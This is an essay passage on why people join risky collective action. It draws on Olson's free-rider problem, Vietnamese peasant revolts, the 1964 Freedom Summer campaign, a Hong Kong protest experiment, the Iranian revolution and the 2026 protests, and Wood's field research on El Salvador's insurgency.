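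Suppose ten families must each repair a section of a dyke, and a single gap will let the flood in. If each of the other nine is 95% likely to do its part, there is a 63% chance that the tenth family's work decides whether the dyke holds. With a hundred families, this chance falls to 0.6%, or to 37% if each of the others is 99% reliable. Dividing the work therefore solves the free-rider problem only if there are few sections or people trust one another a great deal.

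Dividing a large goal into smaller ones works better when each piece is worth having by itself. If thirty tenants force their landlord to cut the rent, they benefit whatever happens in the next province, and one tenant's refusal to help may affect the outcome. In Olson's terms, an organiser who starts with rents and communal land replaces one latent group of millions with many intermediate groups. Independence was harder to divide, because no village could keep the French out alone.

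### Who organises the organisers?

Olson had relied on the history of small trade unions to explain the first-mover problem of who founds the organisation that later hands out rewards. In 1989 the philosopher Jon Elster raised the problem as an objection to selective incentives in general, arguing that how a group able to distribute them forms is as hard to explain as the revolt. The founders must agree on a strategy, find money and face repression before there are any members to share the burden. Courtois and colleagues make the same objection to *The Rational Peasant*, which gives the history of each movement without explaining how its founders overcame free riding.

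Leeson's *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion* uses "first-mover problem" for a different difficulty. Governments punish leaders most severely, so everyone who wants a revolt would rather follow than lead. (Governments also arrest organisers to stop a movement before it grows, as the Russian case will show.) Sailors planning mutinies on British merchant ships in the early 18th century reduced this danger by signing their names in a circle, called a "round robin", so that the captain could not tell who had signed first.

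Small crews made the rest of the problem easier. A typical ship carried 13 to 17 men. Suppose a mutiny has a 90% chance of success if everyone joins, and failure would hurt a sailor as much as success would help him. In Leeson's model, he gains by joining if his help raises the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. One man in a crew of 15 might make that much difference, but one peasant in a province could not. Even on a ship, somebody had to risk approaching the first shipmate.

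**Leadership benefits.** Van Belle argued in 1996 that founders receive prestige, publicity and influence over the movement's aims, which are worth more than anything later members get. Courtois and colleagues object that someone who wants to lead may not become a leader, and that the benefits shrink quickly as others join. They also quote the Nicaraguan revolutionary Daniel Ortega, who in July 1979, days before the dictator fled, doubted that he would live to see victory.

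Vietnam's early Communists could hardly have counted on such rewards. Some party leaders were among the 80 people the French executed after the revolt. Pham Van Dong and Le Duan, who later led the country, were imprisoned on the island of Poulo Condore in the early 1930s. Looking only at founders who later took office makes the gamble seem better than it was, because it excludes those who died.

**Moral commitment.** In his 1991 book on the American civil rights movement, Chong suggested that the first leaders are "purists, zealots, moralists, Kantians". Courtois and colleagues reply that he offered no evidence for this. Even so, the suggestion is more plausible for founders than for a whole movement, because it requires only a few people to have such motives. Duiker cites a source that put membership of the peasant associations in 1930–31 at 35,770, or about 120 for each of the 300 activists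 counted that summer. Unusual devotion might explain why the 300 took part, even if most of the other members needed a different reason to join.

People and institutions abroad bore some of the burden of founding the Vietnamese communist movement. *Vietnamese Communism 1920 1959* recounts that Ho Chi Minh left the country in 1911, became a Marxist in France and did not return for three decades. Foreign training gave the party experienced organisers, and the Soviet state could fund such training from taxes. This helps explain how the Vietnamese party got started, but not how Lenin's party did, since it had no revolutionary government to sponsor it.

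Outside supporters did not control the Vietnamese movement. Duiker notes that letters from the Comintern, Moscow's organisation for foreign Communist parties, often took months to arrive and dealt mainly with a split in the movement. In early September 1930 even the party's provincial committee in Nghe An was not calling for soviets or the seizure of power.

Skocpol (1982) argued in *Peasant mobilisation for the Vietnamese revolution* that nobody could have mobilised Vietnam's peasants for revolution without a different kind of outside help, namely organised parties, the breakdown of colonial rule and the openings created by rivalry between empires. The Viet Minh got its chance in 1945, when the defeated Japanese departed and the French had not yet regained control. In Tullock's terms, the breakdown raised the chance of victory and reduced the risk of punishment. Peasants did revolt in 1930,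 while colonial rule was still intact, although the French crushed them within about a year.

### How much of each account survives

Brocheux (1983), in *Moral Economy or Political Economy?*, argued that Scott and Popkin had generalised from different parts of Vietnam and different periods. In his view, peasants defended customary rights or pursued new opportunities depending on what was at stake. This is sensible, but it predicts little unless someone can say beforehand when peasants will do one or the other.

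Anderson tested the two accounts together in 1997, using data from three villages in Nicaragua and three in Costa Rica. According to Courtois and colleagues, she found that economic and moral concerns were both statistically significant predictors of peasants' political action, moral concerns more so, and concluded that a theory of the subject should combine the two. Greater statistical significance need not mean a larger effect, and six villages are a small base for generalising about peasants. Her data also covered many kinds of political action, most of it presumably less dangerous than revolt. Her findings still count against Lichbach's strong claim, quoted by Courtois and colleagues, that peasants care nothing for broad purposes and join only for particular benefits. Courtois and colleagues cite Tezcür's 2016 study of Kurdish militants as further evidence against that claim. Moral motives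 also appear in the case of El Salvador, discussed later.

Scott therefore explains most convincingly what peasants demanded and whom they attacked. He does not explain why only some people acted on a grievance that a whole province shared, and his claim that precolonial villages were generous remains unproven. Popkin was right that hunger leads to revolt only when people are organised, and he showed that movements could recruit with private benefits. He did not show that people joined the crowds of 1930 for such benefits, or that the benefits could have created the movements that later provided them.

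Lichbach's survey of peasant struggles gives a reason why movements might need both kinds of motive. He found selective incentives in everyday resistance, spontaneous riots and organised rebellions, but concluded that they work only alongside ideology and are counterproductive alone. Governments and the allies of both sides can also offer them, and they compete with rebels for the same peasants, so a movement whose members care only about private benefits can lose them to a landlord or colonial official who offers more.

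## Mississippi, 1964: friends, organisations and free time

Volunteers for Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi, had to fill in an application form, and some later withdrew. The organisers' records therefore include people who considered taking part but did not. Nobody kept such a record of the Vietnamese peasants who considered marching in 1930 and then stayed at home.

About a thousand volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, went to Mississippi in the summer of 1964. Contretemps' *Compte-rendu : "Freedom Summer. Luttes pour les droits civiques", de Doug McAdam*, a French review of a 1988 book by the American sociologist Doug McAdam, recounts the project's history. Black activists from the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee had worked in the state since 1961 but had registered few Black voters. They sought students from universities such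 as Harvard and Stanford because the students' connections might bring publicity and force the federal government to act.

Some volunteers went door to door encouraging Black residents to register to vote. Others taught in "Freedom Schools", which took in 3,000 to 3,500 pupils. According to a passage from McAdam's book quoted in *Indirect activism effects* (2017), about 17,000 Black residents went to the courthouse to apply to register, and state registrars accepted only 1,600 applications.

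The work was dangerous. In June, while volunteers were still in training, the civil rights workers James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner disappeared. Members of the Ku Klux Klan had murdered them. Contretemps reports that by the end of the summer the project had suffered four deaths, 80 beatings and a thousand arrests.

Volunteering was also expensive. The Mississippi Summer Project Committee's *Memo to Accepted Applicants* put bail at around $500 per arrest, and asked volunteers to have the money ready and to help raise funds. The organisation was "absolutely broke", and its workers were going without food. In its *Memo to Accepted Applicants (#2)*, the committee asked volunteers to bring money to live on and repeated that any of them could be arrested, although teachers were less likely to be.

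McAdam called this high-risk, high-cost activism. Costs are the time, money and energy an activity requires, and risks are its legal, social and physical dangers. Signing a petition is usually low in both.

By Tullock's calculation, a student had almost no reason to volunteer in Mississippi. The project offered no pay or political office, and few of the students would ever vote there. Someone who cared about Black residents' right to vote could free ride by leaving the work to the other thousand volunteers.

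### Who went and who withdrew

McAdam found the application forms in an archive in Atlanta. *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) compares 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew (the 1988 book gives 239). The comparison shows why some applicants followed through, but it cannot show why they applied when most Americans did not.

| What McAdam compared | How he measured it | People who went, compared with those who withdrew |
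|---|---|---|
| Ties to the project | Other participants the applicant knew | Had more and stronger ties |
| Organisations | Number the applicant belonged to | Belonged to more |
| Experience | Earlier civil rights activity | Had done more |
| Free time | Marriage, full-time work and age | Were more often married, in full-time work and over 22 |
| Commitment | Support for the project's aims | Were about equally committed |

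Applicants were asked on the form to name people who should receive news of their summer, so McAdam could see when one applicant had named another. He concluded: "Attitudes dispose people to action; social structures enable them to act on these dispositions" (quoted in Milan, *Activism and social linkages*, 2017).

Conviction may still have mattered. Nearly everyone who applied supported the cause, so conviction could explain little of the difference between applicants even if it was the main reason they applied. Similarly, height might do little to predict who scores most among professional basketball players, nearly all of whom are tall.

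The results for organisations are relevant to what the sociologist Anthony Oberschall called bloc recruitment, in which a movement grows by bringing in whole organisations instead of isolated individuals. A student society or church already has leaders, regular meetings and some trust among its members, so a movement that wins it over can skip much of the work of organising. This makes the first-mover problem easier to solve.

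Counting each applicant's memberships is only an indirect test of this idea, since someone can belong to five societies and still travel alone. In *Social networks and social movements*, Fernandez and McAdam (1988) used the memberships of applicants from Wisconsin and Berkeley to map where each person stood in the network of local organisations. Position in the network predicted who went from Wisconsin, even after they allowed for personal background, but not who went from Berkeley. Perhaps Berkeley had so many activists that even poorly connected applicants got encouragement, but a comparison of two campuses cannot establish that.

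Organisations can also discourage their members from protesting. Biggs (2006) analysed a 1962 survey of 255 students at Black colleges in the South to find out who had joined the sit-ins of 1960, when protesters occupied segregated lunch counters. Students who often went to church were less likely to have joined, although the presence of activist ministers made joining more likely. A church could therefore supply a bloc of protesters if its minister supported the protest. The protesters also had stronger grievances and were more optimistic about success than other students.

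### Free time mattered earlier

McAdam defined biographical availability as the absence of personal constraints that may increase what someone gives up or risks by taking part. Researchers usually measure it by age and by whether someone has a job, a spouse or children. A parent who goes to jail leaves someone else to look after the children, while a student on summer holiday may lose only a few weeks' wages.

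Yet the applicants with more commitments were more likely to go. Beyerlein and Hipp (2006) explain this in *A two-stage model for a two-stage process* by separating the decision to volunteer from the decision to follow through. Most people with families and jobs may never have applied, and those who did were probably unusually determined.

Suppose that out of 1,000 single sympathisers 100 apply and 70 go, while out of 1,000 married sympathisers 10 apply and 8 go. Married applicants are then more likely to go than single ones (80% against 70%), but among all sympathisers a single person is almost nine times as likely to go. McAdam had no forms from people who never applied, but he found that applicants had far fewer such commitments than ordinary Americans.

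Beyerlein and Hipp tested their explanation with a 1996 survey of 1,332 American adults. Married people were about 40% less willing than single people to join a march against the government, and workers were less willing than students. Once the researchers accounted for willingness, neither marriage nor work directly affected whether people had marched. Even among those who said they definitely would march, only 23% had done so in the previous five years.

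The survey supports the explanation only in part. Willingness to protest peaked at about 44, when people tend to have many commitments, and having children made little difference. Respondents also reported their marital status and willingness at the time of the survey but marches from before it, so some may have marched while single and married afterwards. Beyerlein and Hipp did test for the possibility that marching had made people more willing to march again, and their results held.

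For Freedom Summer, then, freedom from commitments probably helped to determine who applied, while ties, organisations and experience predicted which applicants went.

### What a friend could change

Friends could have provided the selective incentive that the organisers could not afford. A student who went would have their friends' respect, and one who backed out would have to face them in the autumn. Suppose a student counts the danger and expense of going as a loss of 1,500, and would lose 400 in respect for each friend who went without them. The student stays at home if three friends go, because the lost respect comes to only 1,200, but goes if four do, because it comes to 1,600. The friends' decisions to take part are then strategic complements, because each friend who joins makes the others more willing to join. Olson allowed for this kind of pressure in large groups made up of small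 ones, and a national project that drew on circles of friends at many campuses fits his description.

But friends also give each other information and practical help. They could tell an applicant what the training involved or offer a lift to it, and knowing that a friend was going could settle doubts about whether the project would happen. This would help even someone who did not care what others thought. Friendship can also change how people see themselves. A student who has come to identify as a civil rights activist may find it hard to withdraw even if nobody would find out.

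A fourth possibility is that friends had no effect. The keenest students may have made friends with activists because they were keen, and would have gone to Mississippi anyway. McAdam's comparison of commitment makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because an application form is a crude measure of determination.

All four explanations predict that volunteers would have more friends in the project than people who withdrew. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing what applicants did when their circumstances changed. If a friend dropped out at the last minute, for example, a student who feared that friend's disapproval would lose a reason to go, but a student who had only needed directions from the friend would not. The forms recorded each applicant's ties only once, before the summer, so they contain no evidence of how applicants responded to such changes.

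McAdam's follow-up research in the 1980s faced a similar difficulty. He sent questionnaires to the former applicants he could trace and interviewed 40 volunteers and 40 people who had withdrawn. Contretemps reports that 70% of the volunteers belonged to a political organisation, compared with 50% of those who had withdrawn. The two main predictors of later activism were how many fellow volunteers a person was still in touch with in 1970 and how radical the person had become by the end of the summer. The link between contact and activism could mean that friends kept people active, or that activists kept meeting old friends at protests. McAdam adjusted statistically for other differences between the groups, but he could not adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

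### Paying students to march once

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to draw into a protest. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, did this in Hong Kong, where people marched every 1 July to demand political rights. They studied 849 students at one university. Shortly before the 2017 march, they offered a random selection HK$350, about US$45, for five minutes' help estimating the size of the crowd. Students had to be at the march to do the work, so the fee was in effect a selective incentive.

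Some of the other students received the same offer for reporting on crowding in metro stations a week later, and the rest received no offer. These two groups marched at similar rates, which suggests that extra income or gratitude to the researchers did not explain the results. The researchers therefore combined the two groups into one comparison group.

The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10.6 percentage points. Nobody received an offer in 2018, but the students who had been offered money the year before were still 5.0 points more likely to march. If the offer affected attendance in 2018 only by bringing students to the 2017 march, then going in 2017 raised those students' chance of going in 2018 by 5.0/10.6, or about 47 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 76 points.

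Bursztyn and colleagues also varied how many of a student's classmates received the offer. They divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and made the offer to none, almost none, half or three-quarters of each group. In 2017 the offer worked about equally well whatever the share. In 2018 its lasting effect was 6.3 points larger in groups where half had received it than in groups where almost nobody had, and 11.8 points larger where three-quarters had. Students who had received no offer were not significantly more likely to march when their classmates had received one.

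By June 2018, the students who had received the offer differed little from the others in their political beliefs, their preferences or what they thought other people believed. A week before the second march, they were no more likely to be planning to attend, but more of them went. This fits best with a last-minute influence, such as a friend suggesting a place to meet or asking whether they are coming. It fits less well with a new political identity, which should have affected their plans too. But the experiment cannot separate pressure from help with arrangements or the pleasure of going together.

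New friendships may be the link between the two marches. Students who had received the offer reported more new politically active friends in groups where many classmates had received it too. But while the effect on attendance was larger where three-quarters had received the offer than where half had, the increase in friends was not. The researchers asked these questions after the 2018 march, so some of the friendships may have begun there.

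The experiment adds to McAdam's study by providing evidence that taking part in one protest can cause people to join another, and that this effect depends on who else took part. The offer was made at random, so the students who received it could not have come back simply because they were keener to begin with. The experiment also suggests that a movement may not need to keep paying its members if they return for each other's company after a single reward has brought them together.

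It is less clear how far this applies to Mississippi. The July marches in Hong Kong carried little risk of arrest, as police had arrested only 19 people across roughly 1.35 million attendances since 2003. Company might be enough to get someone to join a peaceful march but not to make them risk a beating. Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed 1,856 people in Denmark's refugee solidarity movement and found that the same people often took part in low-risk and high-risk activities, but that different factors influenced each. The Hong Kong students also reported their own attendance, though the researchers reasonably argue that false reports should not have become more common as more classmates received the offer.

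In a 2019 draft of *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings. González showed that Chilean students became more likely to protest when their peers did, and Enikolopov and colleagues showed that the spread of an online social network increased protest turnout in Russia. The Chilean result is closer to McAdam's because it concerns peer influence. An online network could increase turnout by spreading news of a protest, even if users felt no pressure to attend. But it can also show users which of their friends are going, which would extend the social pressure Olson associated with small groups to a much larger population.

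Friends also helped to draw people into the Leipzig protests of 1989, as a later section describes. Expecting many strangers to turn out can have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment at the same Hong Kong university, students who expected a bigger crowd were less likely to march. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a large crowd of strangers affects whether people think the protest will succeed without them, while a friend's presence affects the experience of going.

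## Iran, 1977–1979: threat and opportunity as triggers

Friendships change slowly, so they cannot explain why far more Iranians protested at the end of 1978 than at the beginning. In January a few thousand people marched in Qom. In December several million marched across the country, three months after troops had fired on a crowd in Tehran. Some researchers think protests grow this suddenly when the state weakens, and others think they do so when the state threatens people.

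### The course of the revolution

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi had ruled since 1941. Eisenstadt explains in *Iran's Islamic Revolution* that the shah owed his political survival to a coup that the United States engineered in 1953, and that he and his father both depended on the armed forces. The shah's best-known opponent, the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini, had lived in exile since 1964.

| Date | What the government did | What followed |
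|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Relaxed censorship, then cracked down in November | Open letters and public meetings, then a lull |
| January 1978 | Police killed protesters in Qom | Mourning marches every 40 days in other cities |
| August 1978 | A new prime minister closed casinos and promised free elections | Very large marches in Tehran in early September |
| 8 September 1978 | Declared martial law; troops fired on a crowd in Jaleh Square | Strikes across the country |
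| November 1978 | Installed a military government, while the shah promised on television to correct past mistakes | Marches by several million people on 10 and 11 December |
| 16 January 1979 | The shah left Iran | The monarchy fell on 11 February |

The opposition said thousands of people died on 8 September, but Iranian researchers later counted fewer than a hundred deaths. *Revolution without Revolutionaries* (2017) describes how some 40,000 oil refinery workers then went on strike and the stoppage spread to the civil service and even to state radio and television. Few people expected the monarchy to fall. According to the sociologist Charles Kurzman, the CIA predicted one hundred days before it fell that the regime would remain stable.

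### Two triggers in one calculation

The sociologists Charles Tilly and Doug McAdam developed the opportunity account in the 1970s and 1980s. People may resent a government for decades, but on this view they act when an opening makes success more likely. In *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, Almeida (2019) writes that researchers usually look for openings such as conflict within the elite, better access to institutions and weaker repression.

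Almeida describes threats as conditions that will get worse if nobody acts against them, and lists four kinds: economic hardship, damage to health or the environment, loss of rights, and state repression. Tilly thought in 1978 that a threat tends to produce more collective action than an opportunity of the same size. Later researchers connected this with prospect theory, the psychological theory that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

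Both accounts describe changes in how joining compares with staying home. The ordinary citizen from Tullock's calculation can serve as an example, without the private reward, since few marchers could hope for office. For this person, punishment has a value of −20,000 if the government survives, the risk of injury −1,500, and the excitement 500.

| Situation | Gain from joining, compared with staying home |
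|---|---|
| The revolt has a 20% chance of winning | −17,000 |
| An opening raises the chance to 60% and halves the punishment | −5,000 |
| No opening, but everyone will lose a further 100,000 if the government survives | −17,000 |
| No opening, but the police are hunting this person, and the movement can hide them | +1,000 |

The opening makes joining less risky, mostly because punishment is now milder and less likely. This person would still need another motive to join, but a weaker one than before would be enough.

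The threat to everyone has almost no effect. One person's help makes the government a millionth less likely to survive, so it saves that person 0.10 on average. If they dread a loss twice as much as they value an equal gain, the figure rises to 0.20. Averting a shared disaster is a public good, so people can free ride on it.

In the last row, arrest would cost the person 60,000. The police have a 50% chance of catching them at home but only a 20% chance if the movement hides them, so joining saves 18,000 on average. Because only people who join get this protection, it is a selective incentive, even though no one hands out rewards. Safety can also be a reason to join an armed group, as the later discussion of fighters in Sierra Leone shows.

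The free-rider problem can remain even when a threat targets particular people. In 2006 the US Congress considered a bill that would have further criminalised undocumented immigrants, and Almeida reports rallies of up to a million people against it. The bill threatened each immigrant personally, but those who marched were no safer from it than those who stayed at home. The marches took place largely where activists had organised "freedom rides" for immigrants three years earlier. Almeida concludes that threatened people need existing organisations, contacts and experience before they can resist.

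In real cases, threat and opportunity usually occur together. Goldstone and Tilly (2001), in *Threat (and Opportunity)*, describe South Africa in the 1980s, where black trade unions had become legal and foreign support was growing. At the same time, local councils were raising rents and evicting people who fell behind, and in 1985 the government declared a state of emergency. Protest accelerated throughout this period. A study of 11 oil and gas pipelines by McAdam and others, which Almeida cites, found that conflict was most common where communities faced both a threat and an opportunity, such as a public consultation.

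### What Iranians thought was happening

The shah's state does not look especially weak in 1978. Abrahamian's *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution* contrasts the Iranian revolution with most others, in which outside forces such as invading armies helped break the old regime. Iran had lost no war, and it had a large army and an active secret police.

If better opportunities for protest brought people out, at least some of them should have noticed those opportunities. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation*, looked for evidence of this and found that a few liberal opponents mentioned better opportunities in 1977, as Khomeini did in one speech. Such remarks disappeared after the crackdown that November. During 1978, as scattered incidents grew into a general strike, Iranians still feared the state but protested anyway. Khomeini's delegates in Tehran, for example,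 kept no minutes or recordings until the revolution had succeeded.

In Kurzman's account, the change was in how people saw the opposition. A cement factory worker said he spoke up once he was certain that the people were against the shah. An old peasant who had moved to Tehran recalled that a few people threw themselves into the streets and that a month later the streets were full. The Iranian sociologist Memar, who has written a critique of Kurzman's argument, describes it as one about a mismatch between people's view of their own strength and the state's capacity for repression.

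Large numbers could make protest safer even if the army stayed as strong. Suppose troops will kill 100 people whatever the size of the crowd. A marcher's risk of death is 1 in 100 in a crowd of 10,000, and 1 in 10,000 in a crowd of a million. This makes the marchers' choices strategic complements, an idea that threshold models of the Leipzig protests develop further. Free riding has the opposite effect, since one more person matters less to a movement that is already winning. Kurzman accepts that both can happen, but points out that researchers usually infer free riding because people rarely admit to it.

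His evidence is limited because most of his witnesses took part in the revolution, and many spoke after it had succeeded, when it was easy to remember having felt confident. Defenders of the opportunity account can also reply that a stronger opposition is itself an opportunity, because it raises the chance of victory. That would save the theory, but observers could no longer identify an opportunity by examining the state, and would need to know what people believed about one another.

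Those beliefs changed quickly. Kurzman thinks that in 1977 only "heroes, fools, and provocateurs" would have told a pollster that they supported a revolution. Many others did not yet want one, even privately. One leftist woman came to admire Islam after seeing the size of a demonstration. Tullock's calculation treats the value of a new government as fixed before the revolt starts, so it cannot represent her change of mind.

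Kurzman suggests that no explanation of the revolution may ever succeed, because the people involved were too confused to know what would happen next. This does not follow, because the structure of an assurance game explains why either everyone or no one joins, even though players can be quite unsure whether the others will.

The threat account has a different difficulty, which is that most of the shah's violence fell on people who went out to protest. The writer Mahmud Golabdareh'i recalled that in late 1978 his brother asked their mother to keep the young people at home the next day, because soldiers would shoot as they had on 8 September. For that family the threat was a reason to stay at home. Activists whom the secret police already knew may have been safer inside the movement, but they were a small part of the December crowds. If the shootings brought out many others, they probably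 did so by making people angry, giving them a sense of duty, or convincing them that their neighbours were angry too.

### Why concessions may not end a protest

A concession gives protesters part of what they want, which should reduce their reason to continue, but it can also suggest that the ruler is weak, as Dempster and colleagues argued about the tsar's reforms of 1905. Leuschner and Hellmeier (2023) tested both possibilities in *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, using data on 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012. Protests that won a concession lasted almost seven days on average, compared with two days for the others. That comparison alone proves little, because long protests have more time to win something. They therefore looked at what happened after each concession and found 40% more protests in the following week.

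This is better evidence, although governments may concede when they expect a protest to grow. Other studies that Leuschner and Hellmeier cite found that protest did not increase after procedural concessions to the Zapatista movement in Mexico, and that concessions in Kyrgyzstan kept protest from spreading.

Leuschner and Hellmeier give two reasons why concessions fail. Protesters' demands grow as they meet and talk, and they have no way to hold an autocrat to a promise once they have gone home. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters at first wanted the government to drop a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. By the time it withdrew the bill, they were also demanding free elections and an inquiry into police violence, and many feared that the bill would return. A 2020 security law did allow such extraditions. People who keep marching because they fear a reversal are defending something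 they have already won, so a concession can create both an opportunity and a new fear of loss.

The shah had the same difficulty. In October 1978 the liberal politician Mehdi Bazargan visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the shah's offer of free parliamentary elections. Bazargan wanted to use parliament as a base for taking power gradually. Khomeini refused, and Bazargan soon joined him. The offer might have divided the opposition a few years earlier, but by the time the shah made it, many Iranians no longer trusted him.

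### When shooting works

In a 1996 study of Iran between 1977 and 1979, the political scientist Karen Rasler found that repression reduced protest at first but increased it some weeks later. According to Leuschner and Hellmeier, her results also showed that mixing concessions with repression raised opposition activity. The table above shows how often the shah combined the two. A citizen watching him could conclude both that protest brought results and that the government was brutal.

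The delay may be partly due to the Shia custom of commemorating the dead on the fortieth day. After each killing, mourners had a date on which to gather without anyone having to organise it. The custom helps explain the timing but not why people attended, since they could have stayed away.

Shadmehr and Boleslavsky, who model mathematically how protest spreads after repression, begin with the shootings of 8 September and cite research on many similar cases. Such cases are a poor guide to how often repression backfires, because a massacre that ends a protest leaves less to study. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite a literature review that found the fewest protests where repression was very light or very heavy. Repression can also change the form of a revolt. Almeida notes that movements in Libya and Syria took up arms after the state met months of peaceful protest with violence, while Jordan's milder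 methods prevented this escalation.

Iran's current rulers have used far more force than the shah did on 8 September. The latest nationwide protests began on 28 December 2025 (UN Human Rights Council, 2026). UN investigators found that security forces killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", including at least 221 children, and detained tens of thousands (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). Security forces also attacked hospitals and arrested the wounded, deterring others from seeking treatment. In Tullock's terms, this increased the harm from injury as well as the punishment. By September 2026, the government had executed at least 29 men over the protests, and more than 70 other people were at risk of execution.

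The crackdown also affected what people thought protest could achieve. On 10 January 2026 a group of prominent Iranians, including the Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, wrote to President Trump that the way out "requires international assistance". MERIP's *Rethinking Political Change in Iran from Protest to War* (2026) describes a growing belief that protest, reform and civic activism have all failed. In 1978, by contrast, a wave of strikes followed the shootings and showed Iranians how many others were still willing to resist.

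Troop loyalty may be another difference. The Middle East Forum's *Why Iran Is Not Repeating 1979* contrasts today's cohesive security forces with the shah's commanders, who hesitated after he left and then abandoned the monarchy. This helps explain why the monarchy fell, but not why millions had marched five weeks before the shah left, when soldiers were still obeying orders. The contrast also fits Tullock's view that a popular revolt fails against an efficient army willing to kill.

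Even so, the killings of January 2026 did not stop protest completely. Hvylya's *Iran's January Massacre Backfires*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that students were demonstrating again before American and Israeli airstrikes began on 28 February. The historian Ansari notes in the same article that protesters also returned after the crackdowns of 2019 and 2022. The war makes it impossible to know whether the students would have drawn in the rest of the country, as the strikers did in the autumn of 1978.

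## El Salvador, 1980–1992: moral and emotional reasons to rebel

Anger may have brought some Iranians onto the streets after the shootings of 1978, but many of those who described their feelings did so only after they had won. In El Salvador, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood began asking villagers during the war why they supported the insurgency. She concluded that moral and emotional motives were essential to it, alongside the desire for land.

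An alliance of landowners and army officers had long dominated the country. When campesinos, as the rural poor call themselves, joined strikes and marches in the 1970s, the security forces killed activists and their relatives. In 1980 several guerrilla groups formed the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), which fought the American-backed government until the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

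### Land for people who did not help

Before the war, almost everyone in the town of Tierra Blanca worked on the Hacienda California, a cotton and cattle estate with its own fortified guard post. The owners retreated to the capital as the violence spread, and in 1983 residents began planting maize and beans on the estate. In *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador*, Wood (2003) studied areas like this one, where both armies operated and neither had full control. From about 1984, anyone who stayed could farm abandoned land, whether or not they supported the guerrillas.

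Residents had to give the guerrillas occasional tortillas and water, and refrain from informing on them. Wood roughly estimates that a third of the campesinos who stayed did more, for example by gathering intelligence or carrying supplies. The other two-thirds farmed the land while their neighbours took the risks.

The war killed an estimated 80,000 to 94,000 people, or about one Salvadoran in 56. In 1981 alone, the Catholic archdiocese recorded 12,501 political murders, and 76% of the victims whose occupation it knew were campesinos. Wood quotes a Freedom Summer volunteer who wrote in a journal that the chance of being killed in Mississippi was 2%, close to the share of Salvadorans who died in the war. According to Courtois and colleagues, the economist James Buchanan, who worked with Tullock, admitted in 1987 that rational choice theory was especially vulnerable to criticism when applied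 to people who join revolutions.

Wood also considered explanations other than land. Poverty does not explain support, because the campesinos who informed for the government or joined its civil patrols were also poor. Some people fled with guerrilla units for protection in the early years, but many later went home or moved to the cities without helping any further. The FMLN could not protect even its strongholds from bombing. Political openings do not explain the timing either, because at several points support deepened as repression worsened.

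She also doubted that old village ties could have forced people to take part, because migration and the spread of large estates had broken up traditional communities long before the 1970s. This argument is less convincing against social pressure in general. Wood herself reports that networks of religious activists mobilised many of the early protesters, and these newer ties could have worked as friendships did among the Mississippi volunteers.

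Selective incentives did matter at the end of the war. The number of participants rose rapidly once it was clear that a peace settlement would give land to the campesinos occupying it. Wood sets this period aside because the prospect of land was now reason enough to join. The increase still supports Olson, since it suggests that many people who had held back would join once they expected a private reward.

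### How Wood gathered her evidence

Wood did 26 months of field research between 1987 and 1996. She started in Tenancingo, a town that the army had bombed and that both sides had agreed to let residents rebuild, and later added four areas in the coastal department of Usulután. In *The Ethical Challenges of Field Research in Conflict Zones* (2006), she reports interviewing more than 200 civilians, eight guerrilla commanders and about two dozen staff of non-governmental organisations. She also spoke to about a dozen landlords, as well as army officers and officials.

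She asked open-ended questions and returned to many of the same people over several years. To protect them, she made no recordings in the countryside and often did not write down names. According to the publisher's summary of *Ethnographic Research in the Shadow of Civil War*, the chapter on her methods, she asked participants why they had supported the insurgency and others why they had not. Local priests and nuns helped her find people who backed neither side.

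In 1992 she asked members of a dozen cooperatives to draw maps of their land before and after the war. Two or more people worked on each pair of maps for two days, without pay, using marker pens on butcher paper. One elderly leader who could not read traced the boundaries with his finger while his grandson followed with a pen. The map of the Hacienda La Normandía before the war shows a National Guard barracks and an airstrip. On the later map the barracks is gone, and cooperative members are growing maize, sesame and chillies on their own plots.

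Wood confirmed the cooperatives' claims to land by visiting the areas and checking records held by the guerrillas, the government and the United Nations. The maps are therefore good evidence of what people had done, but weaker evidence of why they did it. They also offer no comparison with people who stayed out of the insurgency, because insurgent supporters drew all of them.

The interviews allow only a rough comparison. Wood did not try to draw a representative sample, which would have been very difficult in a war. She left out areas the guerrillas firmly controlled, where people could not refuse to support them. She also left out areas with no insurgents, although including one would have given her a clearer contrast. She later wished she had interviewed more non-supporters, because what she learned from them was generally less rich.

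### Three reasons to take part

Wood names three motives for rebelling in a summary of her findings quoted in *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*. Some people valued taking part for its own sake because they believed God wanted social justice. Others acted in defiance of a state that had killed their relatives and neighbours. The third motive was what Wood calls pleasure in agency, the pride people take in changing their own history.

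| Motive | Example from the interviews and maps | Does it depend on success? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part for its own sake | A villager said that God had made the land for everyone, not for the rich | No |
| Defiance | A cooperative member urged on frightened neighbours by reminding them how much blood the struggle had cost | No |
| Pleasure in agency | A mapmaker thanked Wood, in a note on the map, for "a remembrance of my work" | Yes |

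Wood wrote that defiance was "not negated by the unlikeliness of victory". A person who refuses to submit has done so even if the army wins. Pleasure in agency requires some success, but the success can be local. Campesinos who kept a landlord off one estate could be proud of that while the war was still undecided.

In a chapter of *Passionate Politics* (2001), Wood argues that the motives changed during the war. Moral outrage mattered more in the early years, when violence was at its worst and the movement had had little success. As repression eased and cooperatives began to hold land, pride kept earlier supporters involved and brought in new ones.

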